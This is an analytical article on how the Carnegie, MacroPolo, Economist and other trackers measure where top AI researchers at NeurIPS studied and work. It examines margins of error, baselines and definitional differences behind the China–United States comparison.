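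The rankings of institutions also differ, and sampling error cannot be the reason, because MacroPolo ranked institutions on every accepted paper. zhangxinyue reports that Tsinghua and Peking University were in MacroPolo's top five for 2022, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and MIT. In Carnegie's 2022 list, MIT is third, Carnegie Mellon fifth and Peking University eighth. Ma and Yang also place Nanyang Technological University 29th in 2022, although MacroPolo's published ranking stopped at 25. Carnegie therefore seems to have recalculated the ranking, perhaps using a different method from MacroPolo's fractional count, which should have produced much the same order.

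Carnegie most likely rebuilt its 2022 figures from OpenReview profiles. That would make the comparison with 2025 fairer, but the 2022 group would lean towards people who kept publishing, because someone who left research in 2023 had little reason to complete a profile afterwards. And if Carnegie's software used each person's current job instead of the one held in 2022, the baseline would partly describe where those people work now.

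### A check on the OpenReview method

If Carnegie did rebuild the baseline, the 2022 conference has two independent estimates, one from a random sample and one from traced profiles. Comparing them would give a rough test of coverage error.

China and the United States could be level in 2025 only if the traced profiles favored China by 6.4 points. In 2022 the profiles seem to have favored the United States, since the American lead was 19.3 points among them and 14 in MacroPolo's random sample. But MacroPolo's gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the profiles could have favored the United States by as much as 17 points or China by as much as 6.5.

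A bias large enough to produce a tie is only just inside that range. If profile completion was as uneven in 2025 as in 2022, China's first place is safer than the 2025 data alone suggest. But that unevenness may have changed, since a much larger share of authors had full histories in 2025.

### Which changes are larger than the margin of error

The table below gives a separate margin of error for each change, because MacroPolo's 7-point margin does not apply equally to every figure. It shows each margin under both accounts of the baseline, with the small sampling error for 2025 added. The 186-paper column cautiously assumes that a paper's authors are all alike. The 3,150-author column treats the traced authors as if they were a random sample.

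| Change from 2022 to 2025, Carnegie's figures | Points | Margin with 186 papers | Margin with 3,150 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in China | +13.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Working in the United States | −12.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| First degree in China | +11.1 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| First degree in the United States | −6.5 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| China's retention rate | +12.1 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Chinese-educated share of researchers in the United States | +3.9 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
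| First degree in India | −2.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| First degree in South Korea | +0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

The shift in where researchers work is well outside the margin of error whether the baseline came from 186 papers or 3,150 authors. India's decline and the 4-point rise among researchers in the United States would probably be real with the 3,150-author baseline, but would mean little with the 186-paper one. South Korea's gain is too small to establish with either.

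Some of the changes are weaker when measured from MacroPolo's published figures. The American share of the workforce would have fallen by 7.8 points, barely more than the margin of error. The share with an American first degree would have fallen by 4.7 points, which is less than the margin. China would still have gone from 14 points behind the United States to 6.4 points ahead, a swing of about 20 points with a margin of about 12.

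These margins don't include coverage error, but a bias of the same size in both years wouldn't affect the measured change. If traced profiles overstated China's share by 3 points in both 2022 and 2025, the true rise would still be 13.5 points. If the overstatement grew from 1 point in 2022 to 4 in 2025, the true rise would be 10.5 points.

### Chinese graduates in the United States

Whether the Chinese-educated share of researchers in the United States rose or fell depends on the baseline. Ma and Yang cite a 4-point rise to support their takeaway that the country is a magnet for Chinese talent. In Carnegie's data, the share rose from about 31.7% in 2022 (464 of roughly 1,460 researchers working in the United States) to about 35.6% in 2025. Measured from the 38% that ITIF reads off MacroPolo's chart, the share fell by about 2 points.

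Part of the gap between 31.7% and 38% could come from how the two organizations defined an American workplace. MacroPolo's 2019 version of the chart defined it by headquarters, but this made little difference that year. Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions were 15.9% of all top researchers by headquarters (27% of 59%) and 16.2% by location (56% of 29%). Sampling error is a better explanation for 2022, because the margin of error for this subgroup is almost 10 points.

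ITIF concluded that the United States already relied more on Chinese-educated researchers (38%) than on its own graduates (37%) in 2022. A one-point difference is too small to support that conclusion in a sample of this size. In Carnegie's version, American graduates were probably the larger group that year. They would have been the smaller group only if fewer than about 74% of them had stayed in the country, and close to 90% stayed in both 2019 and 2025.

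### The 46 to 1 ratio

The 2022 ratio of 46 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States to one American-educated researcher in China depends on a tiny number of people, whichever dataset it came from.

MacroPolo's published percentages imply that its sample of 867 included about 138 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States and three American-educated researchers in China, a ratio of about 46 to 1. One more American-educated researcher in China would have made the ratio about 35 to 1, and one fewer would have made it 69 to 1. Carnegie's larger dataset had about ten such researchers.

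If the 3,150 authors were a random sample, a count as small as ten would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 25 to 1 to nearly 100 to 1. That range includes the 2025 ratio of 30 to 1, so the reported fall could be due to chance.

Adjusting for the sizes of the two groups gives better evidence of a change. The data had 2.3 times as many people with Chinese first degrees as with American ones in 2022, and 4.3 times as many in 2025, which alone should have pushed the ratio up. In 2022, about 32% of the Chinese-educated group worked in the United States, while about 1.6% of the American-educated group, or ten people, worked in China. A Chinese graduate was therefore about 20 times as likely to work in the United States as an American graduate was to work in China, compared with about seven times in 2025.

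The 2022 figure of 20 is based on only ten people and could plausibly be anything from 11 to 41, but the 2025 figure of seven is outside that range. The imbalance between individual graduates of the two countries has therefore probably shrunk, and by more than the headline ratio. Most of the change came from the American side, where the share of graduates working in China roughly doubled to 3%, although a few errors in the 2022 records could alter that result considerably.

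### Where China's 13.5 points came from

Almost all of the rise came from China's own graduates, whose part of the total is the share by origin times the retention rate:

- 2022: 46.3% × 56.6% = 26.2% of all top researchers
- 2025: 57.4% × 68.7% = 39.4% of all top researchers

This accounts for 13.2 of the 13.5 points. People with foreign first degrees supplied the other 0.3.

If only the share by origin had changed, China's own graduates would have risen 6.3 points, from 26.2% to 32.5% of the total. If only retention had changed, they would have risen 5.6 points. The remaining 1.3 points come from the two together, because the higher retention rate also applied to the additional graduates. If those 1.3 points are split equally, origin accounts for about 7 points and retention for 6.3, or roughly half of the total gain each.

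China needed both a larger share of researchers by origin and a higher retention rate to take first place. If the origin shares had been those of 2025 but China's retention rate had stayed at its 2022 level, about 33.6% of the researchers would have worked in China. That is below the 34.2% in the United States, even if none of the additional researchers leaving China had gone to the United States.

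University AI programs are a plausible source of the growth in Chinese graduates. Ruihan Huang, who worked on the 2022 edition, told MIT Technology Review that China had dramatically expanded its AI programs and had about 2,000 AI majors. Someone who entered one of these programs in 2020 could have graduated in 2024 and written a NeurIPS paper as a first-year doctoral student in 2025.

China's retention rate may also have risen because more Chinese researchers went to graduate school at home. According to MIT Technology Review, 90% of the researchers in the 2022 edition who went to graduate school in China stayed there to work. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, only 10% of Chinese researchers with American graduate degrees returned. As a simplified example, suppose that those two rates held throughout and that every Chinese graduate went to graduate school in either China or the United States. If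 the share who did their graduate work at home then went from 58% to 73%, China's retention rate would rise from 57% to 69%, even if researchers with American doctorates became no more willing to return.

The size of the origin effect is less certain than it appears from the arithmetic. According to ifeng, The Economist put the Chinese-educated share at 29% in 2019, the same as MacroPolo's figure, but at only 51% in 2025.

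### From 2019 to 2025

The change over the full six years is so large that the dispute about 2022 hardly affects it. The American share of the workforce fell from 59% to 34%, and the Chinese share rose from 10.6% to 40.6%. The 2022 baseline does affect the estimated timing of the American decline. Using MacroPolo's 42%, the American share fell 17 percentage points in the first three years and about 8 in the next three, whereas using Carnegie's 46.4%, it fell a little over 12 points in each period.

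China's rise was faster in the first period, at 16 or 17 points depending on the version used, and its causes were much the same as in the second. The Chinese-educated share of authors rose from 29% to 47%, and retention rose from 34% to about 57%, if Carnegie's rate for 2022 is right. Each change accounts for roughly half of the increase. Ma and Yang's two explanations, jobs in China and American visa restrictions, therefore have to account for a rise in retention that was well under way by December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's release.

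MacroPolo's census of oral presenters, the most elite group, offers some support for the earlier trend because it has no sampling error. ITIF reports that the share of these presenters working in the United States fell from 65% in 2019 to 57% in 2022, while the share with a first degree from China rose from 10% to 26%. The US share fell about half as much as it did among authors in general.

Researchers have also become more likely to work in the country where they took their first degree. MacroPolo found that 42% worked in a different country in 2022, down 13 points from 2019. That implies 55% for 2019, but its 2020 analysis gave 53%, so a baseline in this series has been revised slightly before. In the reconstructed counts for 2025, the figure is between 30% and 40% if moves within continental Europe are excluded.

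### How far the comparison is like for like

Ma and Yang write that using NeurIPS "enables apples-to-apples comparisons over time". The study used the same conference and the same definitions of a top researcher, origin and place of work in both years, so the claim is fair to that extent. Many comparisons of national research workforces are less consistent.

The claim is weaker for the data. If the 2022 figures came from MacroPolo's sample, the comparison is between a random sample and researchers selected by how complete their profiles were. If Carnegie rebuilt the 2022 figures from OpenReview, both years use the same source but differ in coverage. Either way, the 2025 edition also includes papers from smaller tracks that MacroPolo left out.

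The conference also grew. MacroPolo's sample implies about 12,450 author names on the 2022 papers, or around 10,000 different people if each had an average of 1.25 papers. The 2025 conference had 25,677, so at least 15,000 of the 2025 authors, about three in five, cannot have been in the 2022 population. On these estimates, the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States roughly doubled, from between 4,200 and 4,600 to about 8,800, while the number in China almost quadrupled, from about 2,800 to 10,400.

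The tracker uses a new group of authors in each edition, so newcomers can change a country's share even if no one moves. Ma and Yang call the series longitudinal, a word that often describes research following the same people. Carnegie could separate the effect of newcomers from that of people moving by comparing where authors with papers in both 2022 and 2025 worked in each year. Their OpenReview profiles already link each person's papers and date each job.

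## How other trackers count, and what they find

The closest check on the Carnegie study comes from The Economist. *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers from the same conference, NeurIPS 2025. Of their almost 4,000 authors, 51% took their first degree in China and 12% in the United States, compared with 57% and 13% in the Carnegie study.

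*China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, an article on the magazine's data in the London newspaper City AM, reports that around 37% of top AI researchers now work in China, compared with Carnegie's 41%. It also reports that nearly 70% of those with a Chinese first degree stayed in China, which matches Carnegie's 69%. It gives no figure for the share working in the United States.

### Three random samples

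Together with MacroPolo's two editions, The Economist's count makes a series of three random samples of papers.

| Share of authors | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |

In this series, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by 4 points after 2022, compared with 11 points in Carnegie's figures. The 4-point rise has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the samples don't establish that the share rose. The share working in China rose by 9 points, slightly more than its margin of error of 7.5 points, compared with 13.5 points in Carnegie's figures.

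The random samples also suggest that retention contributed more to China's gain than the supply of graduates did. In Carnegie's data, a larger supply of Chinese graduates and a higher retention rate each account for about half of the gain. But if China's retention rate rose from 57% to 69%, as Carnegie reports, and its share by origin rose only from 47% to 51%, as in the random samples, retention accounts for about 70%.

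The Economist's figure of 37% for China does not confirm that China is ahead of the United States. If a quarter of authors worked outside both countries, as in Carnegie's data, the American share would be about 38%. If 30% did, the American share would be 33% and China would lead by 4 points. The second case fits The Economist's origin figures better, because 37% of the authors it counted had a first degree from neither country, compared with 29% of Carnegie's.

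The Economist also ranked universities by how many authors took their first degree there. According to 凤凰网, nine of the top ten are Chinese, with Tsinghua accounting for 4% of authors and MIT, the highest-ranked American university, for 1%. Carnegie ranks institutions by current affiliation instead, and its top ten includes five Chinese universities. Tsinghua's 4% is about equal to the share of authors in Carnegie's data who trained at Indian universities.

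### Why Carnegie found more Chinese graduates

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 6-point gap between 57% and 51%. The margin of error for 600 papers is at most about 4 points, and Carnegie's is under 1 point.

Uneven coverage could explain the difference. If The Economist's percentages are right for all 25,677 authors, Carnegie traced about 45% of those with Chinese first degrees, 44% of those with American ones and 32% of everyone else. These rates are possible, but there is no obvious reason why graduates of Chinese and American universities would complete their profiles equally often and everyone else would do so much less often.

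The Economist's Chinese and American shares are both about a tenth lower than Carnegie's. Missing data on first degrees could also produce this pattern. If the magazine could not find a first degree for 11% of its authors but left them in the total, a Chinese share of 57.4% would become 51%, and an American share of 13.3% would become 12%.

MacroPolo seems to have handled missing degrees differently. Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample and found exactly 100 people with Chinese first degrees at American institutions. MacroPolo's published percentages imply about 107 if they refer to all 675 authors (27% of 59% of 675). Rounding alone cannot explain the difference, but the numbers agree if MacroPolo left out about 50 people whose details it could not find. If The Economist did the same, unknown degrees would not have lowered the shares it reported.

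Leaving out people who are hard to trace can still bias the result if they come mostly from one country. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), its first look at NeurIPS authors, acknowledges that it excluded some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it had no information on their undergraduate education. If The Economist had failed to trace 10% of its authors, and 80% of those had Chinese first degrees, the true Chinese share would be about 54%, halfway between The Economist's figure and Carnegie's.

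The two counts may also use different units. The Economist's sample has about 6.6 authors per paper. At that rate, the 5,823 papers of 2025 would have more than 38,000 names on them, which is further evidence that Carnegie's total of 25,677 counts distinct people, averaging 1.5 papers each. If The Economist counted every name on its 600 papers, as MacroPolo's method implies, prolific authors have more weight in its results than in Carnegie's. That could explain the whole gap only if authors with Chinese first degrees averaged about 1.3 papers and everyone else 1.7. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

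The cause is probably a mixture of these. Anyone with both datasets could find out, because about 40% of the authors in The Economist's sample should also be in Carnegie's. If the Chinese share in that sample is several points higher among authors with complete OpenReview profiles than among the rest, coverage is the main reason.

### How many are still students

City AM also reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. If these shares apply to Carnegie's authors, the United States leads among those who have finished their education, because China would keep its lead in that group only if fewer than 41% of its authors were still students.

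The City AM article doesn't make clear whether the student figures describe NeurIPS authors or a much wider population it mentions earlier. "The West" also includes countries other than the United States. But the 30% matches the American share that MacroPolo's 2019 data imply, and a Chinese share of nearly half is plausible for a conference where the presence of Chinese universities has grown so quickly. So it is quite possible that more NeurIPS authors with jobs work in the United States than in China.

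### Affiliations on every paper

Authors list their institutions on their papers, so trackers can check where they work without career histories. For AI World, a European project that maps AI activity, Praas and colleagues took every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper from OpenReview and counted the different institutions on each one.

Their unit is neither a person nor a share of a paper. Consider a paper with four authors at Tsinghua and a fifth who works at both Google and Stanford:

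| Method | Tsinghua | Google | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people, one affiliation each | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| MacroPolo's fractional count | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| AI World's unique affiliations | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The first two rows assume that the fifth author's email address is at Google.) AI World's method gives no extra credit for a large team. It favors institutions that contribute one or two authors to many papers and those whose researchers often hold a second post.

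That probably explains why Google ranks so much higher in AI World's list than in Carnegie's. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that AI World put Tsinghua first, Google second, Peking University third and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences fourth. Carnegie has Google seventh and does not have the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in its top ten. Many of that university's students do their research at one of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes, so their papers may list both the university and the institute. A method that picks one affiliation per person would often credit the institute.

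AI World agrees with Carnegie on the comparison between countries. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) reports that China "has now overtaken all other regions" as the largest contributor to the conference. It compares papers from 2024 and 2025, so the wording suggests that China took the lead late in the three years between Carnegie's two snapshots. The count is good evidence that China ranks first, because it includes every paper and so cannot be affected by uneven profile completion. But it counts affiliations, so a paper with ten authors in Beijing and one in Boston could add the same amount to China and the United States.

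#### Hong Kong

China's lead in the AI World count apparently doesn't depend on Hong Kong, which MacroPolo's rules count as part of China. Praas and colleagues list Hong Kong with Singapore and South Korea among the research hubs outside China, the United States and Europe.

The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports where papers at the 2026 ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, came from. The United States had about 32%, Hong Kong had 7.7%, and mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half. Hong Kong therefore supplied at most about 15% of the combined mainland and Hong Kong total.

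If 15% of Carnegie's 4,174 researchers in China worked in Hong Kong, the mainland would have about 3,550, nearly level with the 3,514 in the United States. At ICLR, the mainland alone led the United States by at least 10 points, so whether Hong Kong counted as part of China did not affect first place. It could easily do so in Carnegie's data, where the lead is smaller.

### The same people six years later

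Sheehan and Zhuang instead examined whether Chinese researchers already in the United States had stayed. They took the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions, and recorded where each worked in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries.

Of those who stayed, 41 work for companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest American technology firms, and 40 are professors. Only six are still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The ten who went to China include two founders of start-ups, two senior people at large technology companies and five professors at leading universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, whom MacroPolo counted in 2019 as a Chinese graduate working in the United States.

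Losing 13 of the 100 people in six years is a little over 2% a year. The sample is small, but if it was random, the true share who stayed is likely between about 79% and 92%, which rules out half the group having left.

This and Carnegie's finding that far more Chinese graduates now work in China can both be true. Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group of people, whereas each edition of the tracker describes a new group, and the new groups are much larger.

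By a rough calculation, the 2019 group has little effect on the 2025 percentages. NeurIPS 2019 had about 4,400 authors, if each had 1.25 papers on average. About 1,280 of them had Chinese first degrees, and some 720 of those were in the United States. If 87% of those 720 stayed there and all published at NeurIPS again in 2025, they would account for about 620 of that year's authors. Applying Carnegie's percentages to the whole 2025 conference gives about 14,700 authors with Chinese first degrees, of whom 3,100 worked in the United States. More than 90% of the 14,700 had no paper at the 2019 conference, and only about a fifth of these newer authors worked in the United States, compared with 56% of the 2019 group.

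By these estimates, the number of Chinese-educated authors in the United States more than quadrupled, while their share of all Chinese-educated authors fell by more than half. Sheehan and Zhuang, using less data, similarly conclude that the United States has kept the researchers it already had but is attracting a smaller share of the next generation.

The 87% also covers people who had already reached an American institution and published at a top conference by 2019, so it may not hold for those who arrived later. City AM reports that around three-fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China. If 90% of those stayed there to work, as in the 2022 edition, they would account for 54 percentage points of China's retention rate of nearly 70%. The other 15 points or so would have to come from the remaining two-fifths, so more than a third of that group would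 now be working in China.

In 2019, about 10% of Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States returned to China. Some of the remaining two-fifths never went to graduate school or are still undergraduates, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that recent graduates of foreign universities return more often than the 2019 group did. A follow-up of the 2022 sample would test this.

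### The first counts of NeurIPS authors

MacroPolo began counting NeurIPS authors before it had a tracker. Joy Dantong Ma, its associate director, found that the number of authors with first degrees from Chinese universities had risen nearly tenfold in a decade, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*. Their share of all authors rose much less, from 14% in 2009 to about a quarter in 2018, because the conference was growing quickly.

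*Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts*, published in May 2019, added where the 2018 authors had studied and worked. It used surnames to save labor. Of the conference's 3,824 authors, 1,087 had Chinese surnames, and MacroPolo looked up a random 69 of them. About 88% were Chinese-born by its rules, which gave an estimate of 955 people. The method misses Chinese-born authors with other surnames, including members of some ethnic minorities and people who changed their name when they married.

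MacroPolo's rules differed from the later ones in two ways. MacroPolo determined an author's country of origin by high school instead of undergraduate degree when it could find the high school, so a Chinese student who left for an American college could still count as Chinese. It also determined place of work by the employer's headquarters instead of the researcher's physical location.

By these rules, 59% of the Chinese-born authors were at American institutions and 33% were at Chinese ones. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7.8 points, but that applies only to the 88% figure. The 59% figure is based on about 61 people, so its margin is about 12 points. An estimate that 78% of those with American graduate degrees had stayed in the United States was based on 14 people, and MacroPolo gives it a margin of 22 points.

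The numbers are small, but the results agree with the first full edition, which a year later found that 56% of Chinese-educated authors were in the United States. The concentration was even higher in the most elite group, the 113 people who wrote oral papers in 2018. Ten of them were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one.

In the same period, Element AI, a Canadian company, ran a broader series called the Global AI Talent Report. It used LinkedIn profiles as well as authors' affiliations at many leading conferences, so it covered people with AI skills who had never published at NeurIPS. LinkedIn was a poor source for China because far fewer researchers there used it.

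### The wider research workforce

Counts of all AI researchers differ much more than counts of NeurIPS authors do. A study by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the British research-technology company Digital Science, used the company's publication database, Dimensions, and found China well ahead of everyone else (Ellis, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, 2025). The study counted 30,000 AI researchers in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025).

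Digital Science's newer count for China is 51,000, 70% higher than its earlier one. A rise that large in little more than a year is hard to explain by new graduates alone. The company may have changed which researchers it counts as active, or which papers it counts as AI.

A report from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, and the Chinese data company Dongbi has almost the same number for China. It found that the Chinese AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, according to *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The Chinese Academy of Sciences had the most researchers, with 3,453, followed by Tsinghua with 2,667 and Peking University with 2,123. Tencent had 992 and Alibaba 633.

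The two sources give very different figures for the United States. Digital Science counts an American workforce of 14,000. The other source puts China at 52,000 and still narrowing the gap, which implies an American workforce of more than 52,000. This almost fourfold difference must come from different definitions. For example, a count that requires several recent AI papers would leave out many company researchers who publish rarely, a group that is large in the United States. A count that includes anyone with one AI-related paper in ten years would include them, along with doctors and physicists who once used a neural network.

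#### People moving to the United States

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a still wider group that includes software developers. It finds that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

The two percentages imply that arrivals fell by a little under half over several years, then by 80% in one. If 100 people moved in 2017, 55 moved in the second-latest year and 11 in the latest. Some of the last drop could be delay in the records, if people take a while to update a profile or publish from a new address, but such a delay would have affected earlier years' reports too.

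Carnegie's net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States is compatible with such a collapse, since it counts everyone who ever came and is still there. Suppose that a tenth of the 2,300 foreign-educated researchers in Carnegie's American total had arrived in each recent year. An 80% fall would then mean about 180 fewer arrivals in one year. If those people all worked elsewhere, the American share would drop from 34.2% to 32.4%. After five years at the lower rate, it would be about 25%. The change would appear in the tracker only gradually, and hardly at all in the 2025 edition, which covers papers submitted in May of that year.

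### Which disagreements come from definitions

The table lists the main conflicts between the trackers. Most are due to different definitions, but the conflicting figures for researchers of Chinese origin at the same conference in the same year are mainly due to a data problem.

| Question | Conflicting results | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many NeurIPS 2025 authors took a first degree in China? | Carnegie 57%, The Economist 51% | Data: incomplete profiles or missing degrees. Counting names instead of people may add to it |
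| How many work in China? | Carnegie 41%, The Economist 37% | Data: within The Economist's margin of error, though coverage may contribute |
| Which institution leads? | Carnegie: Peking University; AI World: Tsinghua; UNIDO and Dongbi: Chinese Academy of Sciences | Definition: how a paper's credit is divided, and whether the count goes beyond NeurIPS |
| Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States? | Sheehan and Zhuang: 87% stayed; Carnegie: 21% of Chinese graduates work there | Definition: people already there in 2019, against all Chinese graduates among the 2025 authors |
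| Is the United States gaining researchers? | Carnegie: net gain of 2,145; Stanford HAI: arrivals down 89% | Definition: everyone who has come over the years, against one year's arrivals |
| Which country has more AI researchers? | Digital Science: China, by 51,000 to 14,000; UNIDO and Dongbi: the United States | Definition: probably how much AI research a person must publish |
| Which country has more AI talent? | Carnegie: China; Stanford HAI: the United States | Definition: NeurIPS authors, against researchers and developers in general |
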